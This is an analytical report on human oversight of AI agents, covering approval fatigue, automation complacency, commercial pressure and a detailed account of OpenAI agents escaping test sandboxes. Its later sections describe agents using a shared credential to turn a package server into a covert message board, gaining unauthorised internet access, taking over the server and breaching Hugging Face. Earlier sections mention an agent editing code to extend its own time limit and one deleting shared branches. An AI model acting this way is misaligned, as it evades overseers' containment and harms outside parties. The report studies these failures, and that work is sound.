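A permission request typically shows a command but not the facts that determine how much harm it could do, such as who else uses the files or whether a backup exists. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent selected branches by name and issued a command to delete the shared copies, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Someone asked to approve that command would have to notice that it applied to the shared copies.

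Showing people everything isn't a solution either. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the log for this one question.

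Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A person asked to approve only the final figures would have had no reason to refuse.

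Passi and Singh recommend that agent developers show a few signs that help people recognise an error in time to act. The laboratory's graph of a fly's left and right front legs is a good example. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so a person could see at a glance that something was wrong if the two lines did not alternate. But some errors would not show in the graph. Python numbers the first frame of a video as zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it as one. An agent that moved data between them without adjusting for this would attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

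### What people lose when a machine does the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a competent person may become a poor supervisor. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. A failure often calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than during normal operation but has had less practice.

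Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. Bainbridge added that operators gain practical knowledge of a plant only by running it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never develop the same skills. A software company could have the same problem if its agents make all the database changes and its programmers only approve them. Her paper makes this plausible but does not measure how quickly programmers lose such skills.

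Supervisors who keep their skills may still check a system less because it usually works. This is called automation complacency, and Uber did too little to prevent it among its operators. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can click "approve" without checking what they are approving.

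Sending staff fewer approval requests reduces fatigue but can increase complacency, because they may see fewer of the agent's mistakes and trust it more than they should. In some of the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, people's supervision lapsed while the agent was still performing as expected.

Continuously watching an agent is no better a safeguard than approving its requests. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. This problem affects people who watch an agent work more than people who respond to its requests, because each request calls for attention.

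Speed creates another difficulty. Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An approval request stops the agent, but the person still has to understand the work that led up to it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A programmer who returns from lunch to an agent's request has had no such preparation.

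As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. Regular practice would use up some of the staff time that a company saves by using agents.

### Delegated discretion and the moral crumple zone

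Passi and Singh argue that approval has a deeper weakness. Someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it "delegated discretion", their term for judgement about how to reach that goal. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Each edit might have looked routine to a person approving edits one at a time, because the fault lay in the choice of method.

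One paper lists four conditions for effective oversight: people must know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and permission requests, but neglect knowledge and observation. A developer can add a confirmation prompt more easily than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a user who can't tell what the agent has done won't know when to press pause.

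The evidence from the laboratory supports the claim that agents' work is hard to review. It is less useful for understanding permission requests, because the scientists examined completed runs instead of approving steps. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closer to measuring how often people miss danger when approving actions, although it does little to explain why they miss it.

A person may also lack the power to refuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators could always do this, but felt free to only when no manager was there. Similarly, a programmer can refuse an agent's request, but may hesitate if refusing would stop work that a manager wants finished that day. Passi and Singh therefore want deployers to name in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials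 or reject its output, and to give those people time for the job.

A company that assigns oversight without these conditions may still blame the overseer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall, by accident or by design, on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

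Elish's concept is a warning about how people assign blame, not proof that every blamed operator was powerless. The Uber operator could have watched the road, although her employer had made it easier for her not to. Amazon's phrase "user error" would fit the pattern if the engineer saw an uninformative request from Kiro, but not if they knowingly approved a deletion. An investigator would need the request and a record of what the engineer knew to tell which happened.

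Passi and Singh apply Elish's concept to agents, but their report does not independently confirm it, because Elish once led a research programme at Data & Society, the institute that published the report.

### What approval can still do

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare and irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of 998,481 sampled tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. If a company with the same mix of actions required approval only for the irreversible ones, it would send 8 requests for every 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read each one properly. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the calls and could not see the wider systems they belonged to. Companies whose agents send emails or payments will have a higher share of irreversible actions.

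A person can also say whether the user wanted the action, which software often gets wrong. In a test by Anthropic, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change could have said at once whether that included overwriting the project's history.

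For these reasons, Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production themselves, and it does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful review. It compares auto mode with the typical user, who approves nearly everything. A careful reviewer with few requests to read might do much better than the paid testers did.

Approval also keeps someone answerable. If a shop deletes a customer's records, the customer can ask who authorised it and why. Some laws require human oversight of AI systems. But a name in an approval log shows only that a person agreed, not that they could have understood the request or refused it.

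### Matching detection to the risk

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors come from universities, companies and civil society groups, proposes that software do most of the watching. Automated monitors would follow an agent's actions as they happen, flag unusual ones, and either stop the agent or alert a person. The strength of the monitoring would depend on three things:

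- the stakes, or how serious a failure could be;
- the reversibility of the agent's actions;
- the agent's affordances, meaning what its design lets it do, such as remember earlier sessions or choose and combine tools by itself.

An agent that summarises documents would need little monitoring, but one that transfers money would need checks before it acts, while it works and across several steps. Like the permission levels in the shop, this reserves human attention for the actions that need it most. The checks across several steps could also catch actions that look harmless individually but cause harm together.

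The proposal is a good answer to approval fatigue and the speed of agents, because software can check every action without getting tired, but it depends on how sensitive the monitor is. The fast first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed in the 52 real cases from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Partnership on AI acknowledges that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

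An alert also does little to make the person receiving it more competent. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then the agent is in difficulty and the user may not have followed its work, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. She also asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working.

A company can often stop a coding agent cheaply, which gives agents an advantage over the systems Bainbridge studied. An aircraft, for example, has to keep flying while the crew work out what is wrong. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If the monitor stops the agent first and then alerts a person, that person has time to read the logs or find a colleague who understands the system. This extra time is a stronger reason to automate detection than the hope that people will respond quickly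 to alarms.

The deployer still decides who has the power to refuse. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that evidence of a failure has to reach people with the authority to intervene. Partnership on AI's monitors could produce that evidence, but the deployer would have to decide who receives an alert and whether that person can keep the agent stopped when others want to restart it.

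## Commercial pressure to deploy quickly

People often have commercial reasons for wanting to restart a stopped agent. The agent may do work that the company would otherwise pay staff to do, or a customer may be waiting for the result. The same reasons lead companies to launch agents before anyone has limited what their access tokens permit or tested the backups. Even a manager who judges the risks accurately may skip a precaution that would be worthwhile when everyone affected is considered, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

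### When a precaution pays

Economists who study accidents often model the choice as follows. A firm picks the level of precaution, x, that minimises

c(x) + s·p(x)·L

Here c(x) is the cost of the precaution, p(x) is the chance of harm, L is the size of the loss, and s is the share of the loss that the firm bears, from 0 to 1. The firm adds precautions as long as each one reduces its own expected loss by more than the precaution costs. Counting everyone's losses would mean setting s to 1, so a firm with a smaller share tends to stop too early.

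Suppose a company is about to connect an agent to its live systems. For $40,000 it could set up restricted accounts and test its backups, which would cut the chance of a $2 million loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The company would bear 30 per cent of the loss, and its customers the rest.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $40,000 |
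| Expected loss to everyone | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$100,000** | **$60,000** |
| Company's share of the expected loss | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total for the company** | **$30,000** | **$46,000** |

The precaution costs $40,000 and prevents $80,000 in expected losses, but the company would bear only $24,000 of those losses, so it skips the precaution. It would pay for the precaution only if it bore at least half of the losses.

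Liability law can raise the company's share of the loss, but only up to what the company can pay. A start-up with $300,000 in assets can pay at most 15 per cent of a $2 million loss, whatever a court orders.

Deadlines can raise the cost of a precaution. If a precaution that costs $40,000 and saves $80,000 also delays the launch, and a competitor takes $50,000 in profit as a result, the precaution costs the company $90,000. Even a company that bore the whole loss would then skip it. But if the competitor serves the customer just as well, the $50,000 has only moved from one company to another, and the precaution still costs society $40,000 and saves $80,000. Competition can therefore make a company too hasty even when it pays for all the damage it causes.

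The share also varies between people in the same company. The manager in the invented shop had promised a working agent before the holiday sales, and would have got the credit for meeting the date. The lost orders harmed the shop and its customers far more than they harmed the manager.

A firm may also skip the precaution because it misjudges the risk. If its managers believe that the precaution would cut the chance of harm only from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, they expect it to save $16,000 and would not spend $40,000 on it, even if the firm bore the whole loss. From outside, this looks the same as passing the cost to customers, but the remedy is better information about accidents, which corrects the firm's estimate, rather than liability, which gives it a reason to care about other people's losses.

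### The race model

The precaution model covers one firm at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

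A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose that all n teams have the same safety level, q, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Two things change:

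- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth q·e, so the gain is ε·q·e/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

The gain and the cost balance when q = μ/(e·n). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team gains an advantage, because each wins half the races, as it would if both chose complete safety. Both would be better off if they agreed to be careful, but each could then gain by slightly lowering its own safety level.

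The next table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and greater enmity both raise the risk in these examples. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so a leader with a close rival takes the greatest risks. Adding teams does not always increase the risk, however. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

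The percentages are not forecasts, because the paper contains no data and nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues say the model could be refined by adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, or a race that unfolds over time. Other simplifications matter more for agents. The race happens once and has a single winner, whereas companies sell to the same customers year after year and can lose them after an accident. The model has no courts or regulators. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down by the same amount, although in practice some cause almost no delay. For example, PocketOS could have kept its token out of a readable file without delaying any product.

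The model explains how companies could each make a sensible choice and together produce a level of risk that none of them wants, and it identifies conditions that would make this worse. Finding out whether a particular company cut a particular precaution because of a rival requires evidence beyond the model.

### Amazon's targets and its 2026 outages

Amazon is the best-documented case of pressure on staff to use AI. HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that the company wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. ("Tokenmaxxing" means running up one's use of AI, which companies measure in tokens of text.) People Matters, citing an internal document seen by Business Insider, reports that about 60 per cent of engineering teams in the retail division had adopted AI practices by February 2026. Amazon expected 80 per cent to do so, and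 wanted most teams to release software three times as fast.

One Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there was "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had said that usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. Denny, a worker quoted in a Guardian article that Nexa Center reposted, said his manager suggested tools from internal hackathons. He found them "half-baked" and said that vetting them added to his work. Amazon replied that it did not mandate the use of AI tools.

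An internal Amazon leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff by their activity on Kiro, the coding agent involved in the December outage in China. Some employees set agents to do needless work to climb it. Amazon shut it down and said a group of employees had built it without formal approval. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and the company switched to measuring how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. The episode is good evidence that ranking people by usage changes what they do. HRD reports wasted computing capacity rather than damage, so the episode supports few conclusions about safety.

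In early March 2026, four severe incidents hit Amazon's online store within a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026).

The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon note, the later of which omitted a reference to AI-assisted changes. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*. The people who wrote the note knew the systems, but the reference may have been a guess that they withdrew for good reason. Nobody has explained why it was removed.

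Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages, and this may be accurate. It says that in one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Although the wiki was also at fault and the engineer could have checked, by this account the tool's advice contributed to the incident. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the cause had nothing to do with AI.

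The reports also conflict over what Amazon changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the senior reviews as fact and draws a lesson about human oversight from them. In a note obtained by CNBC, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. That would be consistent with Amazon's denial if the friction applied to all such changes, whether or not engineers used AI.

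Amazon has also said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon told The Register that this was still its position in March, but it gave no data that would let anyone check the claim.

### Pressure is not yet a cause

An investigator would have to establish several steps to show that commercial pressure caused one of these outages, and there is more public evidence for some of these steps than for others.

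| Step | Public evidence from Amazon |
|---|---|
| Managers pressed staff to use AI or to work faster | Reported targets and statements by employees, though Amazon denies a mandate |
| The pressure changed how the engineer worked | None |
| The engineer's reliance on the tool contributed to the outage | Amazon's own account of the outdated wiki |
| Without the pressure, the outage would not have happened or would have been milder | None |

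The second and fourth steps are the difficult ones. The engineer may have consulted the tool because of a target, or because it was usually quicker than searching the wiki. An engineer under no pressure might have done the same. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in October and January, which may have left too few people to update documents or check changes, but nobody has shown that the cuts played a part either.

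An email in which a manager refuses a review to keep a launch date is direct evidence of the trade-off, particularly if the review would have covered the fault, while a general target shows only the conditions people worked in. If teams with strict targets had more outages than similar teams without them, and the gap appeared only after the targets were introduced, pressure would be a likely cause of some of the outages, though not of any particular one. Amazon could make that comparison from its internal data, but outsiders can't.

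The same caution applies to the Kiro outage, because nothing published so far links the engineer's permissions to a target or a deadline.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from before it set a productivity target until after it met the target. In June 2025, the chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff and told them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

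The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the analysis used the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. In early 2025, these developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month when active. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that, with usage as it was in April 2026, AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Output changed little at the date of the mandate, and most of the gain came as developers used the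 tools for more months.

Unlike Amazon's leaderboard, the target does not seem to have led to much padding. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas developers gaming the count would have split their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review changed much more than the target measured:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
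|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout and handled the increase by approving more changes without comment. This resembles the approval fatigue of people who answer an agent's permission requests, although the researchers did not test whether reviewers had missed anything.

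He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat despite the small decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. If the hurried, thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, at least one of these measures should have changed noticeably.

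Merge and revert rates are weak measures of safety, however. A merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay high because nobody is checking the changes closely. A stable revert rate also hides growth in the number of reverts. A company that reverts 2 per cent of its changes will revert 20 out of 1,000 but 62 out of 3,100, and each may have caused trouble before someone noticed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code will be to maintain. They also had no data on which live systems the agents could reach. A forgotten token with permissions on production systems would show up in the revert rate only long after the danger began, if at all.

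The study also cannot separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the tools, because the mandate applied to everyone from the same day and there was no similar company without one for comparison. Engineers might have adopted AI and overwhelmed their reviewers without the mandate. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and paid for as much of it as staff wanted, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

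*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader analysis of code from 224 organisations, suggests that reduced review is not universal. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for much of it. A company worried about too little review might therefore do better to look at the people producing the most changes than to impose a rule on everyone.

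### Pledges and pauses at model developers

Model developers resemble the teams in the race model more closely than Amazon's retail engineers do. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, but later that year OpenAI paused work more than once and shelved a release.

A pledge to pause whatever competitors do is hard to keep. The developer that stops falls behind, while the public gets only part of the benefit because the others continue. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that such pledges will weaken when rivals are close, and Anthropic's change is consistent with this. A company can also revise a pledge because it now thinks the original conditions were badly drawn, or that stopping alone would leave development to less careful companies. The last reason is also a response to competition, but it differs from wanting to sell more, and the change alone is not enough to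 show which reason was decisive. The change altered Anthropic's promises about its future conduct and is not evidence that it released any particular agent with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's decisions suggest that developers do not always yield to competition. A pause delays a developer's work and a shelved release loses it sales, so both are better evidence of restraint than a promise is. However, OpenAI made these decisions in the same year as the breach of Hugging Face, after its own agents had harmed another company. Stopping after an accident shows that a developer will respond to visible damage, but not that it would have given up a launch to prevent the first accident.

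Pledges are still useful because they let outsiders compare what a company does with what it said it would do. In the race model, an agreement to be careful breaks down when each team can gain by being slightly less careful. A single company's promise has the same weakness unless somebody else can check it and breaking it has consequences for the company.

### Why banks became more careful

Banks responded to the year's incidents by restricting their own agents. Several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had bypassed their restrictions and whether the same could happen at the banks, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard in November. No bank had suffered such an incident.

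According to Reuters' sources, the banks are separating agents from critical systems, narrowing the agents' credentials and limiting how long they can run. They are keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of its actions. They are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent. Because switching off an agent can interrupt a bank's work, they are testing other ways to process loans and detect fraud while it is off. PocketOS and Railway lacked many of these precautions.

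This has two possible explanations under the precaution model. First, a bank probably bears a large share of the loss when an agent fails, since it answers to supervisors and to customers who can take their money elsewhere. Second, the breach changed the banks' estimate of the risk, though not their share of the loss. The company in the earlier example bears $600,000 of a $2 million loss, so a $40,000 precaution pays once it cuts the chance of harm by about 6.7 percentage points. If its managers hear of an accident and conclude that the chance is 10 per cent and that the precaution would reduce it to 2 per cent, they will buy it, even though their share of the loss is still 30 per cent.

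Careful customers also put pressure on AI companies. One source told Reuters that the breach had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. A developer that loses sales after an accident bears more of its cost, and a developer with a good safety record may win those sales. The race model leaves this out because its teams have no customers.

The report is limited as evidence because its sources are unnamed, some of them describe existing controls that banks have only tested or extended, and nobody has measured whether the changes prevent failures. All the major banks still use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management. They have more money and more experience with access controls than a company the size of PocketOS, so smaller deployers may not follow them.

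The banks could react only because the breach became public. If a developer keeps an accident secret, its customers go on underestimating the risk, and the developer avoids the lost sales that would have given it a reason to be more careful.

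## Missed warnings and faulty test setups at AI companies

Warnings can also get lost inside the company that receives them. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent getting around restrictions meant to isolate it. More signs followed in June and early July, but the work went on until agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report, released in August, is the most detailed record of what the company's staff knew and when. The company wrote it about itself, refers to staff by role, and rarely explains their decisions. But outsiders can use the dates in the report to judge each decision by what people could have known at the time.

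### The weeks before the breach

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. Some tasks require extra software packages, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal server that supplied them. It gave many workloads the same credential for that server.

On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. Instead of stopping, the agent tried to get online through the package server, but failed. OpenAI could have checked beforehand that agents could finish each task with the tools they had, or rewarded them for reporting impossible tasks. OpenAI describes no human response at this stage, and a single failed attempt among so many runs would have been hard to spot.

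Four days later another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. At first the agents did not need to exploit a security flaw, because their shared credential let them write to the server. A credential that allowed only downloads would probably have prevented these messages. Like PocketOS, OpenAI had issued a credential that permitted more than the job required.

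By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around then an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorized internet access, which was direct evidence that two kinds of isolation had failed. The team could have asked for the affected runs to stop or made sure that security staff knew. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say what it did with this evidence.

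Stopping the training runs in May might have given OpenAI a better-behaved model as well as a safer network. The research model behind most of the later breach was trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to this model. Training then reinforced the behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July.

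On 26 June agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

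OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A plausible reason is that responders were used to harmless alerts, since a hacking test is bound to set off alarms meant for hackers. But the message board and the route through the network were not part of the test, and the responders had identified both. They could have paused the run until someone who understood the model's behaviour had reviewed their findings.

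Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package server and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weakness the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the server's software.

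The rebuild competently repaired the faults they had found. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a different flaw in the package server, regained internet access and set up a new message board. Staff could not have blocked this flaw in advance because nobody knew about it, but they had just seen agents find another unknown flaw in the same software. They could have kept the tests off until they understood why the agents had taken over the server, or run the tests without the server. OpenAI removed it from the environment after the breach, which suggests that running the tests without it was possible,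 though doing so may have had drawbacks.

Between 11 and 13 July agents gained unauthorised access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and to some private data.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's infrastructure led the company to discover that it was responsible for the attack. On 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracking the same stolen credentials. If the agents had not been active on OpenAI's network after the breach, the company might have taken much longer to discover its responsibility.

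### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have" instead. This is a stronger admission, because OpenAI concedes there that its response fell short and not only that an earlier one was possible. It also accepts in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehaviour contributed to the incident.

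The impossible spreadsheet task is easier to spot in hindsight, so staff can reasonably be excused for missing it. Their conduct on 27 June and 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then they had found the message board, the route through the network and the takeover of the server. They may not have guessed that another company would be the victim, but they had enough evidence to question whether the tests were contained.

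OpenAI also concedes that it did not use software to check the agents' reasoning text in these tests, although it already did so in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different. An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome, since an alert reached people on 27 June and they let the run continue.

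### The dispute over cause

OpenAI attributes the breach to failures of both security and alignment (making models act as people intend). Agents exploited unknown flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested. They also cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this a rare and unexpected combination of events.

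Most parts of the combination were familiar, though the combination itself may have been rare. Impossible tasks and messages between agents had both appeared by mid-May. ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Including unsolved tasks was reasonable, because a test that models can already complete cannot measure further progress. But agents had no good way to give up, and OpenAI examined the pattern only after the breach.

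Outsiders who read OpenAI's report put more weight on management. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to warning signs that staff missed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. If so, some of the decisions in June and July may have come from underestimating the risk rather than from indifference to it.

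Singh objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the label presents their autonomy as the cause and draws attention away from the conditions OpenAI created. He accepts that nobody foresaw exactly what the agents would do. In his view, the companies that build and deploy agents still have to set limits and make sure the limits hold.

The evidence mostly supports him, though OpenAI's own account also includes the company's mistakes, not only the behaviour of rogue agents. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the harness and standing instructions from one of its products, and the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test fell more than a hundredfold. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on a set-up that people had chosen. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to disable a filter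 that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason to leave out an instruction to stay within the test.

The model's training still matters. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, so the setup alone did not determine what each agent did.

Outsiders can't settle how much each cause contributed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover the decisions of May and June. According to Singh, METR acknowledges that it was concerned about whether developers would invite it back and that this influenced judgements during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its main conclusions.

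### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the company's three break-ins to April. All three involved Irregular, a contractor that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI companies. Anthropic found the first signs on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and told Irregular on 27 July.

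Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar problem, according to a separate post by OpenAI. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI explains that the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Meta disclosed its case in early August. It compared the event to "previously reported instances with other companies" in a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026).

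| Company | What happened in the test | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations, in six runs | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access available |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website that it mistook for the fictional target | A misconfiguration in the test environment |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in an outside service | A misconfiguration in the test environment |

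Anthropic calls the same fault both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", but the words suggest different mistakes. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, which a technical check can catch. In a misunderstanding, each company believes something different about the setting, or believes that the other has checked it. Anthropic says neither company knew that the machines were online. Claude was misled by the same unchecked belief, because Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access.

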